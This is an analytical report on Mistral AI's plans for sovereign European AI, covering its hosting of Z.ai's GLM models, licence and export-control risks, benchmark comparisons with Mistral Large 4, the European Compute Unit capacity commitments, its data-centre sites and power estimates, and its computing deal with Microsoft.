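Mistral ran this test and its own model came first, so the top of the ranking deserves some suspicion. The rest is more informative. GLM-5.3 refused slightly more often than Google's Gemma, and the three Chinese models are 43 points apart, so the developer's country is a poor guide to the result. High refusal rates do more to protect other people from misuse than to protect the user from flaws in the model, since a model could refuse every request to write malware and still contain a hidden flaw. Because the weights are public, a determined attacker can also retrain the model to stop refusing.

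### Two governments and the next version

Z.ai can't recall weights it has already published, but it can stop publishing new ones or attach conditions to them. Customers who want GLM to keep improving therefore depend on Z.ai even when Mistral runs the model. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that Z.ai's coding subscribers got GLM-5.4, which can interpret images, on 23 November. The company had not yet given the model's size or any test results. A host can't offer GLM-5.4 unless Z.ai releases the weights or agrees to a private deal.

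The licence terms have also become slightly stricter. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the new licence as almost a copy of MIT, with one added condition for companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in twelve months. The condition looks aimed at the American cloud giants, and Mistral is far too small to be affected. GLM-5.3 Flash still has a plain MIT licence, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

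The trend in Chinese licences is more worrying than the clause itself. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that Western developers are moving to more open licences while leading Chinese ones are becoming more restrictive. Anyone who runs an inference service with Kimi K3, for example, needs a commercial agreement with its developer. If Z.ai adopted the same rule, Mistral would need an agreement with Z.ai, a competitor, to host the next GLM.

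Z.ai also faces US export restrictions, because the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025. American companies need a licence to send it technology covered by US export rules. The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy but doesn't forbid anyone to use its models. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2, and Opper lists seven hosts for GLM-5.3 in the United States. The risk to European customers is mostly indirect, because Zhipu may take longer to produce its next model if it struggles to get good chips. The US government could also restrict the use of Chinese models, which would put Mistral in a difficult position in its American region.

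China could also interrupt the supply of these models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open releases, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 should be exempt. Future open-source exports that fall under the rules would need a simplified licence, which would still give Beijing a say over each release.

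The draft would also cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and APIs. This would work against European sovereignty, because customers could still send their prompts to a Chinese company, while hosting the same models in Europe to keep prompts there could require a licence.

### Why Mistral hosts a competitor

The simplest explanation for hosting GLM-5.2 is that Mistral had no comparable model of its own in August. Its newest large models were Mistral Medium 3.5, from April, and Mistral Large 3, from the previous December. With GLM-5.2, Mistral could offer its customers one of the world's best coding models two months before Mistral Large 4 was ready for a preview.

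Hosting GLM also makes commercial sense. Mistral earns money when customers use its machines, whoever trained the model, and it didn't pay for GLM's training. The company from the earlier example, which paid $1,000 a month for Mistral Large 3, would pay $2,840 for GLM-5.3 and $3,600 for Mistral Medium 3.5, although models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. If Mistral didn't offer GLM, some customers who wanted it would take that work to another European host and might then move the rest of their business there.

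If Mistral fills its data centres with other developers' models, it could gradually become mainly a hosting company, and Europe would lose its best-known model builder. Mistral answered this concern in October by committing to build the world's most capable models and release them openly. Mistral Large 4 supports that answer. It has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres. But those 3,800 GPUs are little more than a quarter of the number that Mistral's March loan paid for, so the hosting business could still outgrow the research.

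Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Those businesses could also choose GLM-5.3, which is close to Large 4. The figures below are those Mistral published, with Opper's figures for the same tests where it lists them.

| Test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 on Opper |
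|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 41% | 40% | 42% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code good enough to merge) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | 36% | not listed |
| Surge AI blind comparison on coding | 64% of prompts | 36% of prompts | not listed |

Mistral Large 4 narrowly leads the first two tests on Mistral's figures and trails on Opper's. Differences in a model's version or settings can easily produce gaps this small, so they are weak evidence for Mistral's claim to have the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral itself calls the result on Artificial Analysis' overall index for coding agents a tie, at 48%. Its stronger claim is that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, which matters to customers who pay by the token.

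In cybersecurity, Large 4 scored well above GLM-5.3 but close to the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 50%. Mistral's summary of the release says Large 4 leads open-weight models in tests of defensive security, but Mistral's chart shows DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open Chinese model, ahead at 57%.

Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluators, compared the models on coding by showing its graders pairs of answers without naming the models. In an earlier round, the graders had scored answers from 1 to 5, and the preview of Large 4 averaged 3.74, GLM-5.3 3.60 and GLM-5.2 3.40. Mistral arranged both rounds, but hiding the names makes favouritism difficult, and the graders preferred Mistral's model both times. Large 4 is therefore at least a credible replacement for GLM in coding, and a European customer that distrusts Z.ai no longer has to accept a much weaker model.

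Mistral also promised a European deployment of Large 4 that it would operate end to end, independently of other digital service providers. It has made no such promise for GLM, so a customer that wants the strictest hosting may have to use Mistral's own model. Customers give up some quality with either model. When the same graders compared Large 4 with Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, they preferred Claude on 78% of prompts.

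## European Compute Units: selling capacity before it is built

Mistral needs chips to run whichever model a customer picks, and the chips it plans to install cost far more than it has. Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports Mensch's estimate that 1 GW of AI capacity takes about $50 billion of investment over five years. The €3 billion that Mistral raised in September would cover about 7% of that. Lenders will probably have to supply much of the rest, and before they lend they want to know who will pay to use the machines. Mistral is trying to answer that question with the European Compute Unit.

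### From a promise to a running machine

Companies first promise to buy computing capacity from Mistral for several years. Mistral shows the total of these promises to banks and investors as evidence of future income, and uses it to plan what to build. Once the machines are running, the companies use the capacity they have bought.

Pooling orders matters because data centres are built at large scale. Twenty companies that each need 2 MW can together get a 40 MW site built, which none of them could do alone.

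Members can spend their units on anything Mistral sells through Mistral Compute, and can change what they buy as their needs change. A bank might rent bare GPUs in the first year to train a model on its own records, then use its remaining units to run that model or to give its staff Mistral's assistant, Vibe. This flexibility is valuable in a five-year contract because few companies can predict which kind of AI they will want in 2031.

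*La Machine #88*, a newsletter on French technology by O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, describes the deadlock that Mistral is trying to break. Lenders want signed contracts before they finance a data centre, but customers want to see the data centre before they sign. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told journalists in Paris that advance purchases of this kind were exactly what Europe needed. He also sells AI to large companies, so he would benefit if they got used to paying early, but his view matches the lenders' behaviour.

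The pooled demand also helps determine what Mistral builds. *Mistral Lays Groundwork for Data Sovereignty With Regional AI Inference* (famesystems, 2026) takes this to mean that buyers will gain a say in it. Mistral doesn't describe a vote or a committee, so buyers may have only the influence that any large customer has. Companies outside the group could find that members have already taken most of a new site.

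### Five years with no early exit

Lacroix told European Business Magazine that members commit for around five years and can't leave early, according to The Next Web. Little else about the terms is public. Mistral's announcement omits the price, volume, delivery dates and what the company would owe a member if a data centre opened late. It is also unclear whether members pay in advance or only once they have access.

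Mistral has not defined the European Compute Unit (ECU). Unlike a kilowatt-hour, which is a fixed amount of energy, an ECU could stand for an hour on a particular chip, a share of a data centre, or a sum of money to spend from Mistral's price list. If it is an hour on a particular chip, the member may be stuck with old equipment in the fourth year. If it is a sum of money, the member can move to newer chips, but Mistral could raise its prices so that each unit buys less.

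The ban on leaving early also fits poorly with the purpose of the scheme. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand argue that sovereignty consists of choice, bargaining power, control over deployment and credible ways out, and doesn't require Europe to make everything itself. A member of the anchor group can still choose its models, including those from other developers, but gives up one of the ways out for five years. If an American company bought Mistral in the second year, a member could leave only if its contract had a clause allowing it, and nobody outside the group knows whether such a clause exists.

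### How the units differ from power contracts

VentureBeat likens ECUs to power purchase agreements, the long-term contracts behind many wind and solar farms. A wind farm developer finds a buyer, such as a steelworks, that gets a predictable price by agreeing to buy the electricity at a set rate for ten or fifteen years. The developer takes the contract to a bank, which lends most of the construction cost because it can see where the repayments will come from.

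The comparison explains the financing well, but a buyer of computing takes more risk than a buyer of electricity. A megawatt-hour will be as useful in 2036 as it is today, but an hour on a 2026 chip will be worth much less in 2031 if newer chips do the same work faster on less power. A steelworks that closes a furnace can usually sell its unwanted electricity on the wholesale market, while a member of Mistral's group could sell unwanted units only if its contract let it transfer them to another company. Power purchase agreements also normally set a latest start date and compensation for missing it. ECU contracts may well do the same, but their terms are private.

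In July 2026 the European Investment Bank, which is owned by the EU's member states, was considering a loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion project by Mistral to install GPUs in France and Sweden. The bank's *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026) attributes Europe's low investment in such projects to high initial costs and uncertainty about both demand and how long the equipment will stay economically useful.

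A firm commitment deals with uncertain demand. It also protects the lender against ageing chips if the loan runs no longer than the contracts, because the lender is repaid before it matters whether anyone still wants the equipment. This may be why Mistral asks for commitments of about five years, while buyers of wind power often sign for ten or more.

### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented. They show how a commitment moves risk from the lender to the buyer.

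A company wants to build a cluster of GPUs for €100 million. It borrows €70 million at 8% interest and repays the loan in equal instalments over five years, which costs about €17.5 million a year. Electricity and staff cost another €5 million a year, so the cluster has to earn at least €22.5 million a year. If customers used all of it at today's prices, it would earn €40 million a year. But suppose customers want only half the capacity and market prices are 30% lower.

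| | Yearly income | Left after loan and running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Full, at today's prices | €40 million | €17.5 million |
| Half full, prices 30% lower, no commitments | €14 million | −€8.5 million |
| Half full, with that half committed at today's prices | €20 million | −€2.5 million |

Without commitments, the company can't repay the bank. With half the cluster committed in advance, the shortfall is only €2.5 million a year, and it almost disappears if the bank lends €60 million instead of €70 million. The bank can finance more than half the cost with little risk from weak demand, even if nobody buys the uncommitted half. The bank still depends on the buyers' ability to pay, so companies as solid as ASML are especially useful members. It is also exposed to construction problems, because buyers who pay on delivery pay nothing until the cluster opens.

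If five firms share the committed half equally, each owes €4 million a year, or €20 million over five years. If market prices then fall by 20% a year after the first year, a firm that bought the same capacity one year at a time would pay €4 million, €3.2 million, €2.6 million, €2 million and €1.6 million, or about €13.4 million in total. The committed firm would pay €6.6 million more. If prices instead rise by 20% a year, the committed firm would save almost €10 million. Such a rise is plausible if computing capacity is as scarce as Mistral says.

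The cost of a delay depends on the contract. If the cluster opens a year late and the firm pays only on delivery, it has to rent machines elsewhere for that year. At a last-minute price 25% above the agreed one, this would cost €5 million, €1 million more than planned. If the firm pays from the day it signs, and the contract still ends after five years, it also pays €4 million for a year in which it gets nothing. Compensation for delay would shift some of this loss to the supplier.

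### What the five members have committed to

The Next Web reports that all five members of the anchor group have signed multi-year commitments. Mistral itself does not say that anyone has signed a contract. It writes only that it "is bringing together" a group whose commitments "can support" infrastructure.

Mistral's post includes statements from chief executives, but these don't oblige their companies to buy anything. Luis Maroto of Amadeus says that businesses need the confidence to make long commitments and that Mistral's project supports this, but he doesn't say that Amadeus has made one. Christophe Fouquet of ASML praises Mistral's scale and staying power. Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM explains why his company chose Mistral's technology, which it is already introducing to thousands of employees. Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts writes about innovating without relying on foreign actors.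 None of the four mentions an amount. The Next Web says Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, also appears in the announcement.

Contracts of some kind probably exist, since Lacroix's remark about early exit would make little sense without them, but each could be worth €5 million or €500 million.

At Mensch's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, the 200 MW that Mistral wants by the end of 2027 would cost about $10 billion. To cover half of that over five years, each of the five members would have to spend an average of $200 million a year with Mistral. That $5 billion would be about three times the value of all Mistral's contracts a year earlier, which The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope* (2025) put at €1.4 billion. The five have probably committed much less, and Mistral will need many more buyers.

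### Buyers with other reasons to sign

ASML is both a customer and a part-owner of Mistral. It led the company's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025. Reuters' *Europe's AI Prospects Improve with ASML Stake in France's Mistral* (2025) reported that ASML's $1.5 billion investment bought an 11% stake and made it the largest shareholder. Mistral's 2026 round will have reduced that percentage unless ASML bought more shares.

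The Next Web points out that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of market demand than an order from a customer with no stake in the company. If ASML's order helped Mistral to borrow, and the new data centres made Mistral worth 10% more, ASML's stake of $1.5 billion would gain $150 million in value. ASML might therefore sign a contract with Mistral that it wouldn't sign with another supplier on the same terms.

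However, ASML does have uses for computing capacity, which it would need to buy from someone. In VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*, an ASML representative described a tool, developed with Mistral's models, that ran 120 times faster than the company's existing method with similar accuracy. Another ASML speaker described AI agents that constantly check the company's code for defects.

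Caisse des Dépôts raises a different doubt, because it belongs to the French state, which wants Mistral to succeed for political reasons. It also co-owns Bpifrance, the public investment bank that has discussed a large data-centre campus near Paris with Mistral. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, citing Reuters, write that the French budget minister, David Amiel, has confirmed that the government will hire only "sovereign" AI providers such as Mistral. According to The Star, President Macron has directly encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral. Orders that come from such encouragement still pay for data centres, but they are poor evidence that companies would choose Mistral without it.

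The two other French members already did business with Mistral. CMA CGM was a customer by 2025, and Cloud Summit's *ASML's historic €1.3 billion bet on European AI sovereignty* put its partnership with Mistral at €100 million. It is unclear whether the August commitment is additional to that sum or includes some of it. Capgemini (2025) announced an expanded partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to sell AI to regulated industries such as finance and defence. It may therefore want capacity for its clients as well as itself, in which case its order depends on how much AI they buy.

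The remaining customer is Amadeus, a Spanish company. The Next Web mentions no stake in Mistral and no state owner for Amadeus, so its order would be the best evidence of independent demand if the size of the order were public.

A good reply to these doubts is that the largest customers of infrastructure often own part of it, because they gain most from its existence. Finnish paper companies, for example, co-own nuclear power stations and take their share of the electricity at cost, and their mills do need that electricity. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand accept that the anchor group's orders are not independent demand, but argue that the scheme is still meaningful given the deadlock between lenders and customers.

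Both readings can be right because they concern different uses of the same contract. A bank that lends against ASML's commitment cares whether ASML will pay, so it hardly matters to the bank that ASML is also a Mistral shareholder. The commitment is much less useful for judging whether Europe's companies want 1 GW of capacity from Mistral, because a shareholder may have other reasons to sign.

ASML's position as both a shareholder in Mistral and a customer also concentrates risk. famesystems sees parallels with the deals between American companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI, in which the same firms invest in, supply and buy from one another. If Mistral's data centres came late or stood half empty, ASML could lose on both its shares and its computing contract.

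### What has followed since August

On the product page for its cloud, Mistral now invites companies to reserve capacity in Europe for long-term growth and promises them "dedicated access". The page doesn't use the name ECU, and it gives no price, minimum quantity or delivery date, so companies have to contact Mistral's sales team to compare the offer with a rival's.

The Next Web suggests watching who signs next. The obvious candidates are the ten launch partners of Mistral Compute, which include Veolia and Schneider Electric, according to ActuIA's *Mistral AI and Nvidia towards a sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe*. None of the ten was in the anchor group in August. They may have had enough capacity already or not wanted to commit to one supplier for five years.

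Some large companies working with Mistral are also helping to plan a possible competitor. Orange, another launch partner, belongs to AION, a consortium bidding to build one of the very large AI computing sites that the EU plans to support, according to the French electricity company EDF, which is also a member. Capgemini, which has committed to Mistral's capacity, belongs to AION too.

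## The data centres behind the 1 GW target

Mistral needs running machines to honour its European Compute Units. It has announced four sites: Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis, south of Paris; Borlänge, in Sweden; and Fouju, south-east of Paris, where it is part of a joint venture. Mistral promises access to "Mistral-built infrastructure", but at the first three sites it builds only the computing system and rents the space from data-centre companies.

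| | Bruyères-le-Châtel | Les Ulis | Borlänge | Fouju |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Eclairion | Digital Realty | EcoDataCenter | Campus AI, the joint venture |
| Owner of the chips | Mistral for the GB300s, not public for the GB200s | Mistral, as far as is known | Mistral, as far as is known | Not public |
| Mistral's power | 44 MW | 10 MW | 23 MW | Up to 200 MW reserved |
| Nvidia chips | GB200 and GB300 | Type not public | Vera Rubin | Type not public |
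| Planned opening | 2025, expansion by mid-2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Present state | First cluster running, full 44 MW unconfirmed | Opening unconfirmed | Under construction | Permits granted, work due to start in September 2026 |

### Bruyères-le-Châtel and the exit of Fluidstack

Mistral's first site is in a commune of just over 3,000 people, 40 km south of Paris. The French company Eclairion owns and runs it, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center* (2026). Eclairion houses chips in separate modular units instead of one large hall. Eclairion and Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, originally planned to deliver a 40 MW cluster to Mistral before the end of 2025, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025).

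The cluster narrowly missed that date. In December Mistral was still running an early test version of its software on the chips, and production work began in February 2026. VentureBeat (2026) reported that at Mistral's conference in May, Lacroix described "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" to get the best speed from the hardware.

A month later it emerged that Fluidstack had withdrawn from both the project with Mistral and Eclairion and a planned 1 GW data centre at Bosquel in northern France, according to TheEnergyMag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The company had won larger contracts in the United States.

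Fluidstack's exit seems to have done Mistral little harm. BeBeez reported in September 2025 that Mistral was working with Eclairion and Scaleway, a French cloud company, to bring the first chips into service. Scaleway was therefore involved six months before news of the exit broke, and the cluster was running by the time it did. The exit did more harm at Bosquel, where the authorities had to reopen the site to other bidders even though the French grid operator had made it a priority for a fast connection. Another company could step in much more easily at Bruyères because the site already had a building, a landlord and a customer.

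### How many chips fit into 44 MW

Mistral bought its second batch of chips for Bruyères, 13,800 GB300s, with its March 2026 bank loan. Linklaters expected them to enter service in the second quarter of 2026. Adding the 18,000 older GB200s would bring the total to 31,800 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the published power figures.

The 44 MW reported for Mistral near Paris is almost certainly a total that includes its older chips. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, writes that the new chips would raise Mistral's capacity to 44 MW. The Next Web treats a 40 MW cluster hosted by Scaleway and a 44 MW facility as separate sites, which would give Mistral 84 MW near Paris. That total is also unlikely because DCD reported that Eclairion's whole site offers up to 60 MW.

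The 40 MW is probably the size that Fluidstack and Eclairion planned for the site in 2025. It can't be what the older chips use, because that would leave only 4 MW for the 13,800 new ones, or about 290 watts each, and a single GB300 can draw up to 1,400 watts.

That still leaves more chips than 44 MW can power. Nvidia sells these chips in racks of 72, and a rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts with GB200s and 135 with GB300s. At those rates, 18,000 GB200s would need 30 MW and 13,800 GB300s would need 26 MW, or about 56 MW in total. Cooling doesn't explain the difference, because Laurent describes the 44 MW as IT power, which counts only the computing equipment.

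The chips may rarely all run at full power, but it seems more likely that there are fewer of them than reported. The March 2025 plan, written before the first rack arrived, gave the number as 18,000. NVIDIA was still using that figure in June 2026, when it wrote that Mistral had 18,000 GB200 "systems" in operation. If the GB300s take 26 MW of the 44 MW, the remaining 18 MW is enough for about 11,000 GB200s. Mistral hasn't said how it divides the power between the two types.

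It is also unclear whether the expansion opened on time. The first GB300s reached Mistral in December 2025, before the loan closed. But in June 2026, with the second quarter nearly over, NVIDIA still wrote that Mistral "is building" its 44 MW data centre. Mistral expected to have 44 MW of capacity by the middle of 2026, but nobody has publicly confirmed that all of it is running.

### Les Ulis

In May, Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) announced a second French site, a 10 MW facility at Les Ulis, also south of Paris. The site is only for inference. Mistral planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026, but the opening is unconfirmed. Mistral hasn't named the chips, but 10 MW would power about 5,000 GB300s.

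A small site can be useful for inference because a customer's request needs only a few chips. Mistral can therefore spread this work over several small sites, wherever it can find space. Training a large model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips to work on the same task and exchange results constantly, so they need to be close together.

At Les Ulis, Mistral is installing a cluster on an existing campus that belongs to Digital Realty, a data-centre company listed in New York (Digital Realty, 2026). Structure Research's *Mistral AI deploys with Digital Realty in Paris, France* (2026) identifies it as the company's Paris South campus. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) incorrectly called Les Ulis a new data centre that Mistral would build. Because the campus already exists, Mistral could plan to open within about four months of the announcement.

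Mistral says that Les Ulis gives it "direct control over capacity". That is a fair description of the chips, but an American landlord controls the building, its power supply and its cooling. Using an American landlord is an odd choice for a company selling independence from American suppliers, though such landlords don't normally handle their tenants' data.

### Borlänge

Mistral's first site outside France is at Kvarnsveden, a former paper mill in the Swedish town of Borlänge. The Swedish company EcoDataCenter will design, build and operate the data centre, according to Datacenter Forum. Mistral will fill it with Vera Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300.

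Mistral's share of the Borlänge campus is still small. Baxtel's *EcoDataCenter*, an entry in an industry directory, puts the first two buildings at 24 MW, of which Mistral has leased 23 MW. Both are due in 2027, and a third is due in early 2028. Rowley's *EcoDataCenter breaks ground on mega campus in Borlänge* reported that EcoDataCenter had started construction and aimed to finish the first building in early 2027. The site will have access to 250 MW of electricity at launch and could eventually take 600 MW, but Baxtel says the full campus of up to nine buildings will take eight to ten years.

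The Borlänge site also allows a rough check on the cost of Mistral's plans. BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) puts the investment at €1.2 billion, or $1.42 billion. For 23 MW, that is about $62 billion per gigawatt, roughly a quarter more than Mensch's estimate of $50 billion. Some of the money may be for later phases, which would bring the two figures closer.

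### Fouju, the shared campus

Campus AI, at Fouju in Seine-et-Marne, is by far the largest site. Mistral owns it jointly with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Emirati technology investor MGX. The French commission for public debate describes a plan for about a dozen data centres on 70 hectares, connected to two 400-kilovolt power lines (CNDP, 2026).

The partners expect Fouju to reach 1.4 GW, but not by 2030. RTE (2026), the French grid operator, has signed a contract to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW before the end of 2029. It has also agreed to design the connection so that capacity can later grow to 1.4 GW, but has given no date for that increase.

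In June 2026 Mistral reserved up to 200 MW at the Campus IA site as the first founding customer, according to the local authority's timetable, *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (Communauté de communes Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, 2026). The environmental permits followed in July and the building permit on 28 August. Work on the first phase was due to start in September, and the first three data centres should be ready in early 2028.

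Mistral's reservation could take up most of that phase. RTE's 240 MW has to power the cooling as well as the computers. If cooling and other losses add a fifth to the computers' consumption, 240 MW supports 200 MW of computing.

### Whether Fouju counts towards the gigawatt

Mistral hasn't said whether the joint campus is part of its 1 GW target. NVIDIA mentions Mistral's 200 MW roadmap and says Mistral is "also" working on Campus AI, which suggests the two plans are separate. On its product page, Mistral refers only to capacity "across the EU, by 2030", which could easily include a campus it partly owns.

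At least part of Fouju probably has to count towards the 1 GW target. Bruyères, Les Ulis and the leased part of Borlänge come to 77 MW. Adding the 200 MW at Fouju gives 277 MW, a little over a quarter of the target. Taking over the entire Borlänge campus at its full 600 MW would bring the total to about 850 MW, but that campus probably won't be complete by 2030. Without Fouju, Mistral would need several large sites that it hasn't announced.

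Counting the whole 1.4 GW would be misleading, because Mistral is one of four shareholders and the venture's president calls the campus an open platform. But Mistral could reserve more of it. Gulf Today (2026) reported in June that the partners now want 3 GW across France, starting with a second site, and that Mistral will get access to capacity at each site. This access looks like the most realistic route to 1 GW.

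### The targets and the pace they require

Mistral would need about 4.5 times its scheduled 44 MW to reach 200 MW by the end of 2027, and about 23 times to reach 1 GW by the end of 2030. It began buying equipment in April 2025, so even if it reached 44 MW on schedule in June 2026, it had added only about 3 MW a month. To meet the later targets, it would then need to add almost 9 MW a month until the end of 2027 and about 22 MW a month over the following three years.

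The 2027 target is the harder one to match to Mistral's announced sites. Its three rented sites leave it 123 MW short, and Fouju's first buildings will open a few months too late to count. heise online's *European AI Autonomy* reported in March that the target exceeded the capacity of the sites known at the time, and Mistral has since added only Les Ulis for 2027. Closing the gap would take about twelve more sites the size of Les Ulis. Mistral could do this if enough finished space is available to rent, since it allowed only a few months to move into Les Ulis. Some of the capacity will go to Microsoft, which rents machines from Mistral in France and Sweden.

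The target may also be less demanding than it appears. Linklaters wrote that Mistral's ambition is to "secure" 200 MW by the end of 2027, which could mean either signing for capacity or having machines running. Mistral has arguably done the first already by reserving 200 MW at Fouju, but it has about a year to find the rest of the running capacity. It needs that capacity in operation because it has committed to ECUs.

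### What could hold the sites up

At both of Mistral's large sites, the power should arrive before the buildings that need it, although electricity is the usual explanation for delays to data centres in Europe. Borlänge will have access to 250 MW when it has buildings for 24 MW, and RTE has promised Fouju its first 240 MW by the end of 2027, a few months before the first data centres open. Chang (2026) did report, in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, that French officials and investors were worried about limits on the grid.

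This is partly because the developers picked unusually good sites. Paper mills use a lot of electricity, which probably helps explain why so much was available in Borlänge, although the local utility still has to build two substations beside the server halls. Fouju is the first project to use RTE's "fast track", a procedure that the French energy regulator approved in 2025 for a limited number of suitable sites. Mistral's next sites may be harder to connect, because the pledges that Chang describes would add about 10 GW of computing capacity in France, and all of those projects will need connections too.

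At Fouju, the permits took longer to obtain than the connection contract. The partners announced the campus in May 2025 and received the building permit 15 months later, after a public consultation, a change to the local land-use plan and a month-long public inquiry. Archaeologists are excavating 15 hectares of the site until the end of 2026. The local authority's timetable has first-phase work starting in September 2026, but its overview puts that work in 2027 and 2028, so the September date may refer only to preparatory work.

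In Sweden, EcoDataCenter's local company had applied by March 2025 to the environmental court near Stockholm for a permit to build and run backup generators with a data centre, according to the court's notice (Nacka tingsrätt, *Kungörelse*, 2025). The municipality was supportive, and the chairman of its board said in EcoDataCenter's statement on the start of construction that he looked forward to seeing the old mill come back to life.

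Later projects may be less welcome. RTÉ reported growing resistance to data centres in some communities. Opponents can cite *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation published on 3 December, which found that Europe's planned data centres could increase electricity use tenfold and cancel out gains from renewable energy.

Chips are a different kind of constraint because they take time to put into production after they arrive. At Bruyères, seven months passed between the arrival of the first racks and the start of production work. If Mistral took as long again, the chips for its 2027 target would have to arrive by about May of that year. Mistral should be faster the second time because it has already written the software and trained the staff, but Borlänge will use a new generation of chips, which may bring new faults. NVIDIA says that Foxconn and Bull will produce Vera Rubin systems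 in the Czech Republic and France, which could at least shorten shipping times.

Those chips also need liquid cooling. A rack that draws 120 kilowatts gives off as much heat as about 60 electric heaters in the space of a large wardrobe, and fans can't remove it fast enough. Many older data centres can't use liquid cooling without a refit, which limits the finished space that Mistral can rent. Fouju's designers want to cool the campus without consuming water, according to Gulf Today, which should make the project easier to defend to local people.

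The last constraint is Mistral's reliance on other companies to build the data centres, and Fluidstack showed how quickly one of them can leave. Mistral depends on Eclairion and EcoDataCenter to finish their halls and on Campus AI's contractors at Fouju. World Construction Network reports that one of these contractors, the French group Eiffage, will supply an electrical substation using a type of insulating gas that Campus AI says is new in France at this voltage. The gas is better for the climate, but the lack of experience with it in France could also cause delays.

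### How large a gigawatt is

With 1 GW, Mistral would be a major operator in Europe, but not by the standards of American AI companies. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would each reach about 1 GW during 2026. Any site that did would already have the capacity Mistral hopes to have across Europe in 2030. Mistral's 44 MW is about 4% of 1 GW.

When Fluidstack left France, it had an agreement to build $50 billion of data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Mensch estimates that Mistral's entire gigawatt of capacity would cost the same amount.

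But Mistral doesn't need to match these companies to serve European businesses. It trained Mistral Large 4 on 3,800 GPUs, which would draw about 7 MW if they were GB300s. A gigawatt is about 140 times that. Even if Mistral trained much larger models, most of the capacity would be left for customers, and the risk is that too few of them would want it.

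## Microsoft and the other partners who finance the plan

On 21 July 2026, three weeks before Mistral presented its plan for sovereign AI, the American company Microsoft agreed to use some of Mistral's machines in Europe. When Microsoft announced its first partnership with Mistral in 2024, Mistral was the one using Microsoft's machines.

### What Microsoft agreed to buy

Microsoft and Mistral (2026) call their agreement a "multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft". Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Europe, and Microsoft will use part of the expanded capacity to develop AI and run its own cloud services. Azure customers will also be able to build software on Mistral's data centres in France, according to *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Dastin, 2026).

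Several journalists described the deal as Microsoft funding Mistral's expansion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, wrote that Microsoft would "bankroll" a large part of it. The companies themselves say only that Microsoft has committed to using capacity, which makes it a customer. Neither has said whether Microsoft will pay anything before the machines are running. If Microsoft pays only for what it uses, Mistral still has to raise the construction money elsewhere, though it can show lenders Microsoft's commitment.

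The companies disclosed neither the exact value of the deal nor the amount of computing power involved, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power*, and Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics. For European customers, the most important missing number is the share of Mistral's capacity reserved for Microsoft. It is also unclear who would get priority if computing power ran short.

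The length of the deal is vague too. According to Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, Microsoft described its commitment as tied to the production of Vera Rubin chips rather than as a fixed multi-year contract. Patience works for Futurum, a research firm whose clients include many technology companies. Microsoft also compared its role to that of an anchor tenant, like a supermarket whose lease helps a developer finance a shopping centre, although a supermarket usually signs for many years.

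Figures that Mensch gave under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry on 12 May allow a rough estimate of Microsoft's share (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that one GPU needs about 2 kilowatts and that 1 gigawatt can earn about $20 billion a year, twice its yearly cost. A gigawatt would therefore power about 500,000 GPUs, each costing about $20,000 a year and earning about $40,000. Microsoft would presumably pay between those two amounts a year for each GPU.

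If the deal is worth $2 billion, the least that "multibillion" can mean, and lasts five years, Microsoft would pay $400 million a year. That is enough for 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs, which would need 20 to 40 MW. Even this deal could use all of Mistral's 23 MW at Borlänge. A $5 billion deal over the same period would need 50 to 100 MW, a quarter to a half of the capacity Mistral wants by the end of 2027.

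### Mistral's models in Microsoft's products

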